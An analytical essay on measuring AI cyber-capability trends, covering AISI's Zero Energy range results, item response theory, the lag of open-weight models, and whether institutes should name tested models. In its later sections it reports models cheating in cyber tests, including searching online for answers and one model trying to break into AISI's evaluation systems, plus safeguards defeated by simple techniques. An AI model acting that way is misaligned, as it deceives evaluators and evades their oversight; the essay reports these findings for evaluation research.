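The AI Security Institute warned in April that environments without defences, such as these two ranges, would soon be so easy that evaluators could not use them to tell the most capable models apart or to assess trends.

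### Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, which later issued a warning about the results. The hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The range has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no planted route for the attacker to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

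Models solved the range the first time AISI used it, as The Jakarta Post reported. The table takes its success counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and its median times and costs from Help Net Security.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
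| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, the one cited in news reports, took just over five hours. It cost about $50, according to Engadget.

AISI had spent five months building the range. In that time, time horizons roughly double if the doubling time is 4.7 months, and grow three- to fivefold at the faster rate in AISI's July study, one doubling every 67 to 91 days. A range that is only slightly too hard for the best models when work begins will therefore probably be too easy by the time it is ready. The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that AISI raised its forecasts throughout 2026 and progress still exceeded them.

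AISI attached several caveats to the results. It tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. The range had automated defences, but no human or AI team responded to alerts. The simulated company was small and kept everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services. But AISI also called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", saying that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve them.

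AISI also set up the network incorrectly, so the models started with more access to internal systems than it had intended, although they had no login credentials. The results are evidence of what the models can do once they are inside a network, and much weaker evidence of whether they could get in. The mistake may explain part of the two Astra models' success, but it probably does not explain why they did so much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

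### Why one range cannot give a rate

Zero Energy is good evidence that cyber ability rose between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but it cannot show by how much. A model with a 78% chance of success on each run would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20 (0.78¹²). Twelve successes are therefore compatible with any success rate above roughly 78%, and twelve failures with any rate below roughly 22%.

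Suppose one model fails all 12 runs and the next succeeds in all 12. These results fit a rise in the underlying success rate from 22% to 78%, but also a rise from 0.1% to 99.9%. On the logistic curve used for time horizons, with a slope of 1, the first rise takes about 2.5 doublings of the horizon and the second takes about 14.

The size of the gap also depends on the difficulty of the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on the company's own network attack simulations and the newer GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. The gap was six points on that test and 100 points on Zero Energy, and neither number measures how much better the newer model is. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", so its hardest targets may have been better protected than Zero Energy.

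The dates on which models first solved two different ranges are not enough to calculate a doubling time either. Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in April, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra five months later. To turn those five months into a doubling time, AISI would need to know how long Zero Energy would take a human expert. The table shows the doubling time for three invented values of that figure, starting from the 20 hours that AISI estimates for "The Last Ones".

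| Assumed expert time for Zero Energy | Doublings from 20 hours | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1 | 5 months |
| 160 hours | 3 | 1.7 months |
| 640 hours | 5 | 1 month |

This time is hard to estimate without a known route, because nobody can list the steps in advance and ask how long each would take. The two results also differ in reliability, since Mythos Preview completed its range in only three of ten runs. AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so one of them might have been able to solve it before GPT-6 Astra came out.

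AISI could learn more from the runs it already has. The simulated network has three separate parts, so AISI could record how far each of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs got. Time and cost can also distinguish between models that always succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and about 60% cheaper. But developers' prices and computers affect those figures, so the number of tokens used would be a better measure.

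### Joining an old suite to a new one

To continue a series on a harder suite, evaluators need to include some tasks from the old suite or run some of the same models on both suites.

Common tasks are more convenient because AISI already has older models' results on them and does not need access to those models again. But the tasks must be hard enough that newer models sometimes fail, and even the longest narrow tasks are no longer hard enough for the best models. Common models avoid this problem, but old closed models may no longer be available, so open-weight models are the most reliable links.

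Either way, evaluators need a formula that relates scores to ability. Item response theory, a family of statistical models for developing and analysing tests, provides one by placing test takers and questions on the same scale. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends the theory for AI benchmarks, partly because it shows whether the questions suit the models' ability.

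Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a similar formula for whole benchmarks:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The curve has the same shape as the one for time horizons, but the difficulty comes from the models' scores instead of from human times. If α is 1, the formula can be rearranged to:

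C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

Suppose an institute tests three models, A, B and C, released a year apart. It runs A only on the old suite, C only on the new one, and B on both. The percentages in brackets are the formula's predictions for the tests the institute did not run.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | (1%) | −1.5 |
| B | 82% | 18% | 1.5 |
| C | (99%) | 82% | 4.5 |

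Only differences in ability matter, so the institute can set the old suite's difficulty at zero. B scores 82% on that suite, so its ability is 1.5. B scores 18% on the new suite, which places it 1.5 units below that suite's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. C scores 82% on the new suite, so its ability is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5.

Ability rose by three units each year. On the old suite alone, scores would have risen by 64 points and then by 17, so progress would have seemed to slow down. On the new suite alone, they would have risen by 17 points and then by 64, so progress would have seemed to speed up.

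The link depends heavily on B. If each suite has 50 tasks, the standard error of the three-unit difference between the suites is about 0.5. An error in either of B's scores could look like a sudden jump or stall where the series switches suites. Running several models on both suites would reduce the error in the link. If the institute also has to estimate α for the new suite, it needs to run at least two models on both.

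### When no model scores in the middle

Suppose B does not exist, and the institute runs A and C on both suites instead. A solves none of the 50 new tasks, and C solves all 50 old ones.

A score of zero out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, so A's ability is at least 2.8 units below the new suite's difficulty. Since A's ability is −1.5, the new suite's difficulty is at least 1.3. C's perfect score on the old suite gives the same minimum. Neither result gives a maximum, so C's ability could be 2.8, 4.5 or 20. The institute knows that ability rose by at least 4.3 units from A to C, but it cannot calculate a rate.

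*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) explains why scores in the middle are valuable. It uses a standard measure of how precisely a test estimates ability, in which a question contributes more when its difficulty is close to the model's ability. With the formula above, the contribution is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so one well-matched question contributes about as much as 25 questions that the model almost always answers correctly.

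A suite whose questions vary widely in difficulty is therefore more likely to overlap with its successor. The same paper found that the questions in BoolQ and HellaSwag, two public benchmarks, hardly differ in difficulty. Tests like these can measure models precisely only within a narrow range of ability.

AISI has this problem with Zero Energy, because each of the three models it tested scored either 0% or 100%. It could look for a model between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, or it could lower the token limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit near that number would have made it fail about half the time, though the scores would then partly measure how efficiently models use tokens.

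AISI should also avoid treating the steps of a range as separate tasks. Item response theory assumes that, for a model of a given ability, success on one task does not change the chance of success on another. But in a range, a model that fails an early step may never attempt the later ones, so the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" contain much less information than 32 independent tasks would.

### Epoch AI's combined index

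Ho and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied their formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, to increase the overlap in results that the common scale depends on, and set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at zero. Epoch AI uses the method, with a different numerical scale, for its regularly updated Capabilities Index.

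They found that the ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A unit of ability has no obvious meaning, so they compared their estimates with METR's time horizons for the same models. Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. This makes it possible to convert the annual rise into a doubling time:

doubling time = 12 × ln(2) ÷ (3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 4.1 months

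They estimate that the natural logarithm of the horizon rises by 3.69 with each unit of ability. They round the doubling time to around five months in the main text but give four in a footnote.

The index has a milder version of the problem with A and C. Most scores on the newest benchmarks are close to zero, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. Many of their scores also come from other organisations, which did not always use the same scaffold for each model.

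A single measure of ability can also be misleading when models have different strengths. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. AISI could have the same problem when it links its narrow tasks to its ranges, because a model might become much better at planning long attacks without improving as much at individual skills. It could check this by using several linking models. If the estimated gap in difficulty between the two suites varies widely from one model to another, the suites probably measure different abilities.

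AISI has an important advantage over Epoch AI because it has its own records of each attempt at each task. Ho and colleagues had to use average scores because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. Under their method, splitting one benchmark into two doubles its weight, even though the results have not changed. AISI could avoid this by fitting the model to individual tasks.

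Even a well-linked series is weak evidence by itself that the pace of progress has changed. The combined scores suggest that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024. But when Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it found an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

### Chain-linking

Statistical offices face a similar problem with price indices, because the goods people buy change over time. When an office introduces a new basket, it can price both the old and new baskets in the same period. In a method called chain-linking, it measures price growth up to that period with the old basket and after that period with the new one, then multiplies the two.

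AISI could do the same with time horizons. If model B's horizon is four times A's on the old suite, and C's is three times B's on the new suite, then C's horizon is 12 times A's. B's horizon can differ between the suites because the calculation uses only the ratios. The method needs a model like B whose horizon can be measured on both suites.

Errors compound with each new link. If every change of suite exaggerates growth by 10%, five changes exaggerate it by 61% (1.1⁵). An institute that replaces its tests every few months could end up with a misleading long-run trend even if each link looks accurate. It can limit this by using each suite for as long as possible and testing models on more than one suite at a time.

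AISI will soon have to make such a link, because its planned changes to Zero Energy will make it a different test. It plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If AISI runs the same models on both versions, it can estimate how much the original mistake helped them. But if GPT-6.2 Astra also solves every run of the new version, AISI will again need a weaker model or a tighter token limit to measure the difference in difficulty.

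## Measuring how far one group of models trails another

Governments want to know how fast the best models are improving and how soon open-weight models, or models from a rival country, will have the same abilities. To measure this lag, an evaluator usually finds the earlier leading model whose score a trailing model matches, then counts the months between the two releases.

The measured lag depends on what counts as a match. Suppose closed models set records of 50 points in month 4 and 70 points in month 10, and an open-weight model scores 68 in month 12. Its lag is eight months if measured from the last record it beat, but two months if measured from when closed models first passed 68 points. An evaluator who treats 68 and 70 as roughly equal would also get two months. The answers differ so much because leading models come out at irregular intervals and often improve in large jumps.

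AISI used the first rule in the Trends Report, looking for the first open model to match or surpass each closed leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the second. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index. Closed models had reached that score 3.4 months earlier with GPT-5.4, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

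The first rule's average excludes closed models that no open model has matched yet. Suppose open models matched three leading closed models after four, five and six months, while a fourth has stayed ahead for nine months so far. The average lag for the three matched models is five months, but including the fourth would raise it to at least six. AISI's charts still show these unmatched models, marked with dotted lines.

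A shorter lag doesn't always mean a smaller difference in ability. If the leaders' time horizon doubles every eight months, models that trail by eight months have half the leaders' horizon. If the doubling time falls to four months, models that trail by four months still have half the leaders' horizon.

### The Trends Report's estimate

The Trends Report uses outside data to estimate that open models lag by four to eight months. The four-month figure comes from eight Artificial Analysis benchmarks, and the eight-month figure, which AISI called an upper bound, comes from METR's 50% time horizons.

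AISI suggested two explanations for the difference. Developers behind the frontier may tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or open models may be worse at long tasks. Both could be true, and either would mean the four-month figure understates how far open models trail on long, unfamiliar work.

The report's summary says the gap narrowed over two years. Its main text says only that the gap narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, and that what happened after that depends on the test used.

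### AISI's July 2026 study

In July 2026 AISI published its first analysis of the lag between open-weight and closed models based on its own tests. It compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on 70 narrow cyber tasks and on its cyber ranges. It chose these two because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
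|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | none (below Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025) | more than 7 months |

AISI's headline estimate is that the two models trail by four to seven months. That is right for GLM-5.2 but too low for V4-Pro, which did worse on the range than a closed model that was seven months older and not a leader in cyber.

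AISI considers the narrow-task results stronger evidence than the range results because it has only a few ranges. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four difficulty levels. It was still comparable to the same models when AISI used its full suite of 96 tasks and raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million. On the range "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked cyber skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

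AISI's earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found a lag of six to ten months. The new results on narrow tasks show a lag clearly shorter than six months, but the new results on ranges do not. AISI has not published the 2025 results model by model, so outsiders cannot check how much of the narrowing comes from the choice of models.

The study also compared costs, using the developers' advertised prices:

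| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Range run of 100 million tokens | about $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2), $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
| Average task, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Average task, Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

The per-task cost figures cover only tasks that both models solved on every attempt, so they are a poor guide to the cost of difficult work. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, whose prices may differ. The choice of comparison model matters even more. V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's largest models. But when CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar overall ability, V4-Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

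AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its setup for them. Safeguards barely affected the results. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. AISI warned against applying the lag to anything other than cyber.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI had planned to test Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, once its weights were public, but it published results a little earlier, on 23 July, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts.

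The two institutes didn't give the lag in months, but AISI's earlier results allow a rough estimate. Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 steps, which puts Kimi K3 about five months behind it. Measured by the first complete attack instead, Kimi K3 was only about three months behind Claude Mythos Preview, although Mythos Preview succeeded more often.

Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on this one benchmark because the way the model was hosted limited what the institutes could run.

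Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference of six could easily be chance. On this test, an open-weight model took about four months to catch up with the large jump of April 2026.

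Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in warning about open ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis from Epoch AI, combines cyber benchmarks into one index and conflicts somewhat with Anthropic's finding. A lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3, at its release, level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 may be better at exploits than at other cyber skills, which could explain the difference.

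### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI names the models it tests and compares American models with Chinese ones, while AISI compares closed models with open ones. The two comparisons overlap heavily because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

CAISI's first such evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a press release from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The release did not express this gap as a lag in months.

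In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and performed similarly to GPT-5. CAISI used item response theory to combine results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, weighting five domains equally. It also fitted trend lines to each country's leading models, which again gave a lag of about eight months.

On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

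DeepSeek's own results make the lag look much smaller. They put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The benchmarks explain much of the difference:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
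| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

The first two tests are nearly saturated, and a developer that reported only tests like these could claim almost no lag.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) shows that the lag also varies by subject. It found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, but similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber, a lag of four months. AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber using different tasks, which is good evidence that the result does not depend on either institute's choice of tests.

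The political framing of CAISI's work gives readers a reason to suspect that the agency might choose tests on which Chinese models do badly. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST announced the first results with a statement from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates".

CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. The set could still favour American models, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. However, V4 Pro also did poorly on ARC-AGI-2, which an independent foundation built. CAISI ran the open-weight models on its own servers and reproduced some of the developers' scores to check that its setup worked. It tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt from Z.ai that raised scores by 5 to 10%.

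CAISI has also published findings that do not support the slogan. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. It also reported that by May 2026 DeepSeek's new model was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. Because CAISI reported both results, its measurements look more trustworthy than the press release that introduced them.

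### Why Epoch AI gets a smaller number

Four weeks after CAISI published its estimate of an eight-month lag, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

Epoch AI's definition of a match is generous. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model scored higher in at least 5% of bootstrap samples. When it instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

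The measured lag also depends on the date we count from. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. That was above GPT-5, which had scored 150.0 eight months earlier, and below Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The lag is eight months if we count from GPT-5's release, as CAISI did for V4 Pro, and five if we count from the day Gemini 3 Pro moved the frontier past Kimi K2.6's score. The choice of starting date cannot explain the whole difference, because CAISI's trend lines smooth over release dates and still give eight months.

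The rest probably comes from the tests. Epoch AI relies mostly on public benchmarks and acknowledges that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also noted that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers that may serve them badly. CAISI avoided that problem by hosting the models itself.

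The estimates also differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, while AISI found that the lag in cyber skills had shrunk. Both could be right, since they cover different skills and periods, but neither supports a general claim that open models are catching up.

### What defenders can plan for

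AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Defenders without early access benefit much less. Anthropic tried to use this time by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The team also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of its tests.

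If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model with the cyber ability of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027. Defenders should probably plan for the early end of that range, because Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" only about three months after the first closed model did. The NCSC's December advice fits such a short deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and take offline any old systems they cannot patch.

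These dates are planning assumptions. AISI said its July result does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Whether they do depends partly on how much computing power their developers can get and whether those developers keep publishing their best models.

The lag also does not show when attacks will start, because attackers can do damage with models well behind the frontier. The NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had risen significantly since September 2026, as reported in O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. They used no new vulnerabilities but could attack faster and more persistently at low cost.

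Some defenders must act well before the next open-weight release. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

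## Deciding what to name, withhold or delay

When AISI publishes a trend, it can leave out the names of the models, the content of the tasks or the results for each model. It can also publish everything after a delay. A reason that justifies one of these choices often doesn't justify another.

| What AISI holds back | Main reasons | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Names of models and developers | Companies stay willing to cooperate, AISI avoids ranking them, and attackers get no list of weak models | They cannot tell whose protection is weak or which models are missing |
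| Task content and methods | Tasks could help attackers, and models could learn the answers | They cannot check whether the tasks measure what AISI claims |
| Results for each model | Companies want to keep commercial information private | They cannot recalculate the trend |
| Results, for a time | AISI needs to check its work, and developers need time to fix weaknesses | They plan with figures that are out of date |

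In February 2024 AISI said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It would publish "a select portion" of its results, with limits on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. The UK government's factsheet on the Trends Report lists transparency, trust and openness as reasons for publishing. These aims conflict with the 2024 policy, because readers have to trust results they cannot check.

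### What anonymity hides

The Trends Report's figures on safeguards show most clearly what readers lose when models are not named. Readers know that AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards and over seven hours to defeat a later model's, but not which company made each model. If one company made both, it improved its safeguards a great deal, but if the models came from two companies, the first may not have improved at all. The UK government's press release treated the gap as progress, though it also said that protection varies across companies.

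AISI made several other comparisons without naming the models. Its experts needed very different amounts of time to get the same kind of biological information from two recent models by different developers. One model's safeguards were much easier to defeat on other subjects than on biology. Open-weight models' safeguards could be defeated about as quickly as those of the less protected closed models. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them. This is a strong argument for naming models, because a company that expects the public to see its result has a reason to make more effort. Customers could also avoid the models with the weakest safeguards.

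The main argument against naming the models is that it would direct attackers to them. Anonymity would do little to slow experts, because the 10-minute test relied on a weakness that was already public. An expert who needed 10 minutes per model could check five models for it in less than an hour. Anonymity does more to hinder novices, who would otherwise get a ready-made list of targets. AISI therefore has a good reason to withhold a name until the developer has fixed the weakness, but a poor reason to withhold it for years.

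Some findings are useful even when the models are not named. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a science benchmark, with how well the models resisted attacks from a public competition described in its joint paper with the company Gray Swan AI. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the differences in robustness. Buyers therefore cannot assume that a more capable model is better protected.

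The number of models matters more here than their names. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that AISI evaluated 22 anonymised models, and that 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards produced more than 62,000 harmful results. These numbers probably describe the same competition. An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, positive or negative. If the measured correlation is 0.31, then with only 22 models the true one could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.65. Capability therefore looks like a poor guide to how well a model resists attack, but a moderate link is still possible.

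Even in this case, it would help to know which models shared a developer. Each company's newer models might be better protected than its older ones, while the companies with the most capable models spent the least on protection. The correlation between capability and protection across all models could then be close to zero, even though the two rose together within every company.

### Code names and release dates

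The colour names in AISI's first technical post let readers follow a model from one test to the next. For example, AISI reported that the Green model was slightly weaker than human experts in chemistry and biology and completed under 10% of the short agent tasks. Green also complied with up to 28% of AISI's private harmful questions when AISI used no attack. But Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models these were or whether AISI had tested the latest versions. AISI gave each developer the detailed findings for its own model.

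The Trends Report omits even code names, so readers cannot tell whether the model that led in cyber also led in biology. However, AISI plotted results by release date, and each step in a best-so-far line is one model's score. Readers can sometimes identify that model by comparing the step's date with a list of releases.

This leaves little anonymity, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose AISI tested 30 models that came out at random times over the 46 months from January 2022 to October 2025. If a reader can date a step to within a week, there is an 86% chance that no other tested model came out that week. Readers would identify fewer models than this suggests, but still some, because real releases often cluster and readers don't know which models AISI tested.

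AISI could make models harder to identify by giving only the quarter of release. In the same example, each model would then share its quarter with about two others on average. But if AISI plotted every model in the middle of its quarter, each date could be wrong by up to a month and a half. Suppose two models were plotted 12 months apart and the second had four times the time horizon of the first. The doubling time would appear to be six months, but the models could have come out anywhere from nine to 15 months apart, so the true doubling time could be anywhere from 4.5 to 7.5 months. Over a short period, dates vague enough to protect the names can make the trend unreliable.

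Partial anonymity can also lead readers to blame the wrong company. The Trends Report names OpenAI and Anthropic when it describes new kinds of safeguards, so readers may assume that the well-protected model came from one of them and the poorly protected one from a competitor.

### What outsiders need from the data

AISI checked its 4.7-month doubling time by leaving out one model at a time, but this check can miss a trend that depends on a single developer. Suppose three developers release five models, each of which sets a record:

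| Model | Developer | Month of release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 0 | 10 minutes |
| B | X | 4 | 16 minutes |
| C | Y | 8 | 25 minutes |
| D | Z | 11 | 100 minutes |
| E | Z | 12 | 110 minutes |

An exponential curve fitted to all five models gives a doubling time of 3.3 months. Leaving out both of developer Z's models raises it to about six months, although leaving out any single model gives between 2.7 and 3.6 months. An outsider with this table could discover that the fast trend depends on one company's models, but not if AISI publishes only the doubling time and its own check.

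Outsiders could refit the curve, change the starting date or drop models just as well if the table used code names for the models and developers. But to check whether AISI chose models fairly, they need the real names, because they have to compare the models AISI tested with all those it could have tested.

Commercial confidentiality is a weak reason to withhold results for a model that is already on sale, because competitors can buy access and test it themselves. It is a better reason before release, when even the model's existence may be secret. It also applies to some extent to tests run with the filters off, since competitors cannot run those on a closed model.

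AISI's wish not to rank companies is more reasonable, because readers tend to make too much of small differences. But error bars and raw counts deal with that problem better than anonymity does, because they let readers judge whether a difference could be chance. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in July 2026 AISI published how often five named models tried to cheat in its cyber tests. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If AISI ran both models equally often and the runs were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) and GPT-5.5 (11.4%) could easily be chance.

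Rankings are harder to defend when the methods are secret, because a company cannot publicly contest a test that nobody else has seen. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic objected to the lack of standard methods across the British and American institutes. If the two institutes ranked the same models differently, outsiders would need to know how the tests differed to decide which ranking to believe.

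### The case for secret tasks

AISI has better reasons to withhold its tasks than to withhold names. Some tasks could help people do harm, and published answers can make a test useless. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* summarizes criticism by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, including that developers can game an evaluation by training their models on it.

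The Ada Lovelace Institute's post *Safety first?* (May 2024) also criticised AISI's usual lack of access to developers' training data. This strengthens the case for secrecy, because if AISI cannot check whether a model has seen a task, the safest course is to keep the task secret.

Newer models can also look for answers during the test. The Decoder reports that searching the internet for solutions was a common way for models to cheat, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did it the most. Keeping a task out of the training data would therefore not be enough if its solution were online.

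In 2024 AISI tried to measure the effect of leaked answers. It wrote 10 private cyber problems and found that models did about as well on them as on public ones, so leaks probably did not explain the results. But with 10 problems and a success rate of about 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage on the public problems.

Outsiders cannot find faults in tasks that are kept secret. In its July post on cheating, the AI Security Institute disclosed that it had accidentally made one cyber test impossible for any model to solve. Failing such a test reveals nothing about a model's ability, but it would look like any other failure in a chart of averages.

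AISI reduces this problem somewhat by publishing its tools. It released Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, under an open-source licence, and later did the same with a version for cyber tests. Outsiders can therefore check much of the testing software, but not the tasks. AISI could also publish some of the easier cyber tasks that every leading model now solves. Outsiders could then judge whether it had set the difficulty levels sensibly, and contamination would matter little because these tasks no longer distinguish between the best models. AISI would still have to withhold any tasks that could help an attacker.

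### The move to named results

AISI had named models before 2026, in its two joint evaluations with the American institute, but each covered a single model. Raconteur noted that these were the only detailed evaluations AISI had published, although it had tested many more models anonymously.

Naming models became normal in 2026. AISI published separate cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring, then named both in its May update on the trend in cyber capabilities. Readers could therefore see that models from two companies had exceeded the earlier trend, which anonymous data points would not have shown.

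The change was not complete. In its post on cheating, AISI gave each model's cheating rate by name but did not identify the model in the most serious case. That model had run code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and AISI calls it only "the model tested". In December, Taylor and colleagues still listed one model under a code name in their report on monitoring, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

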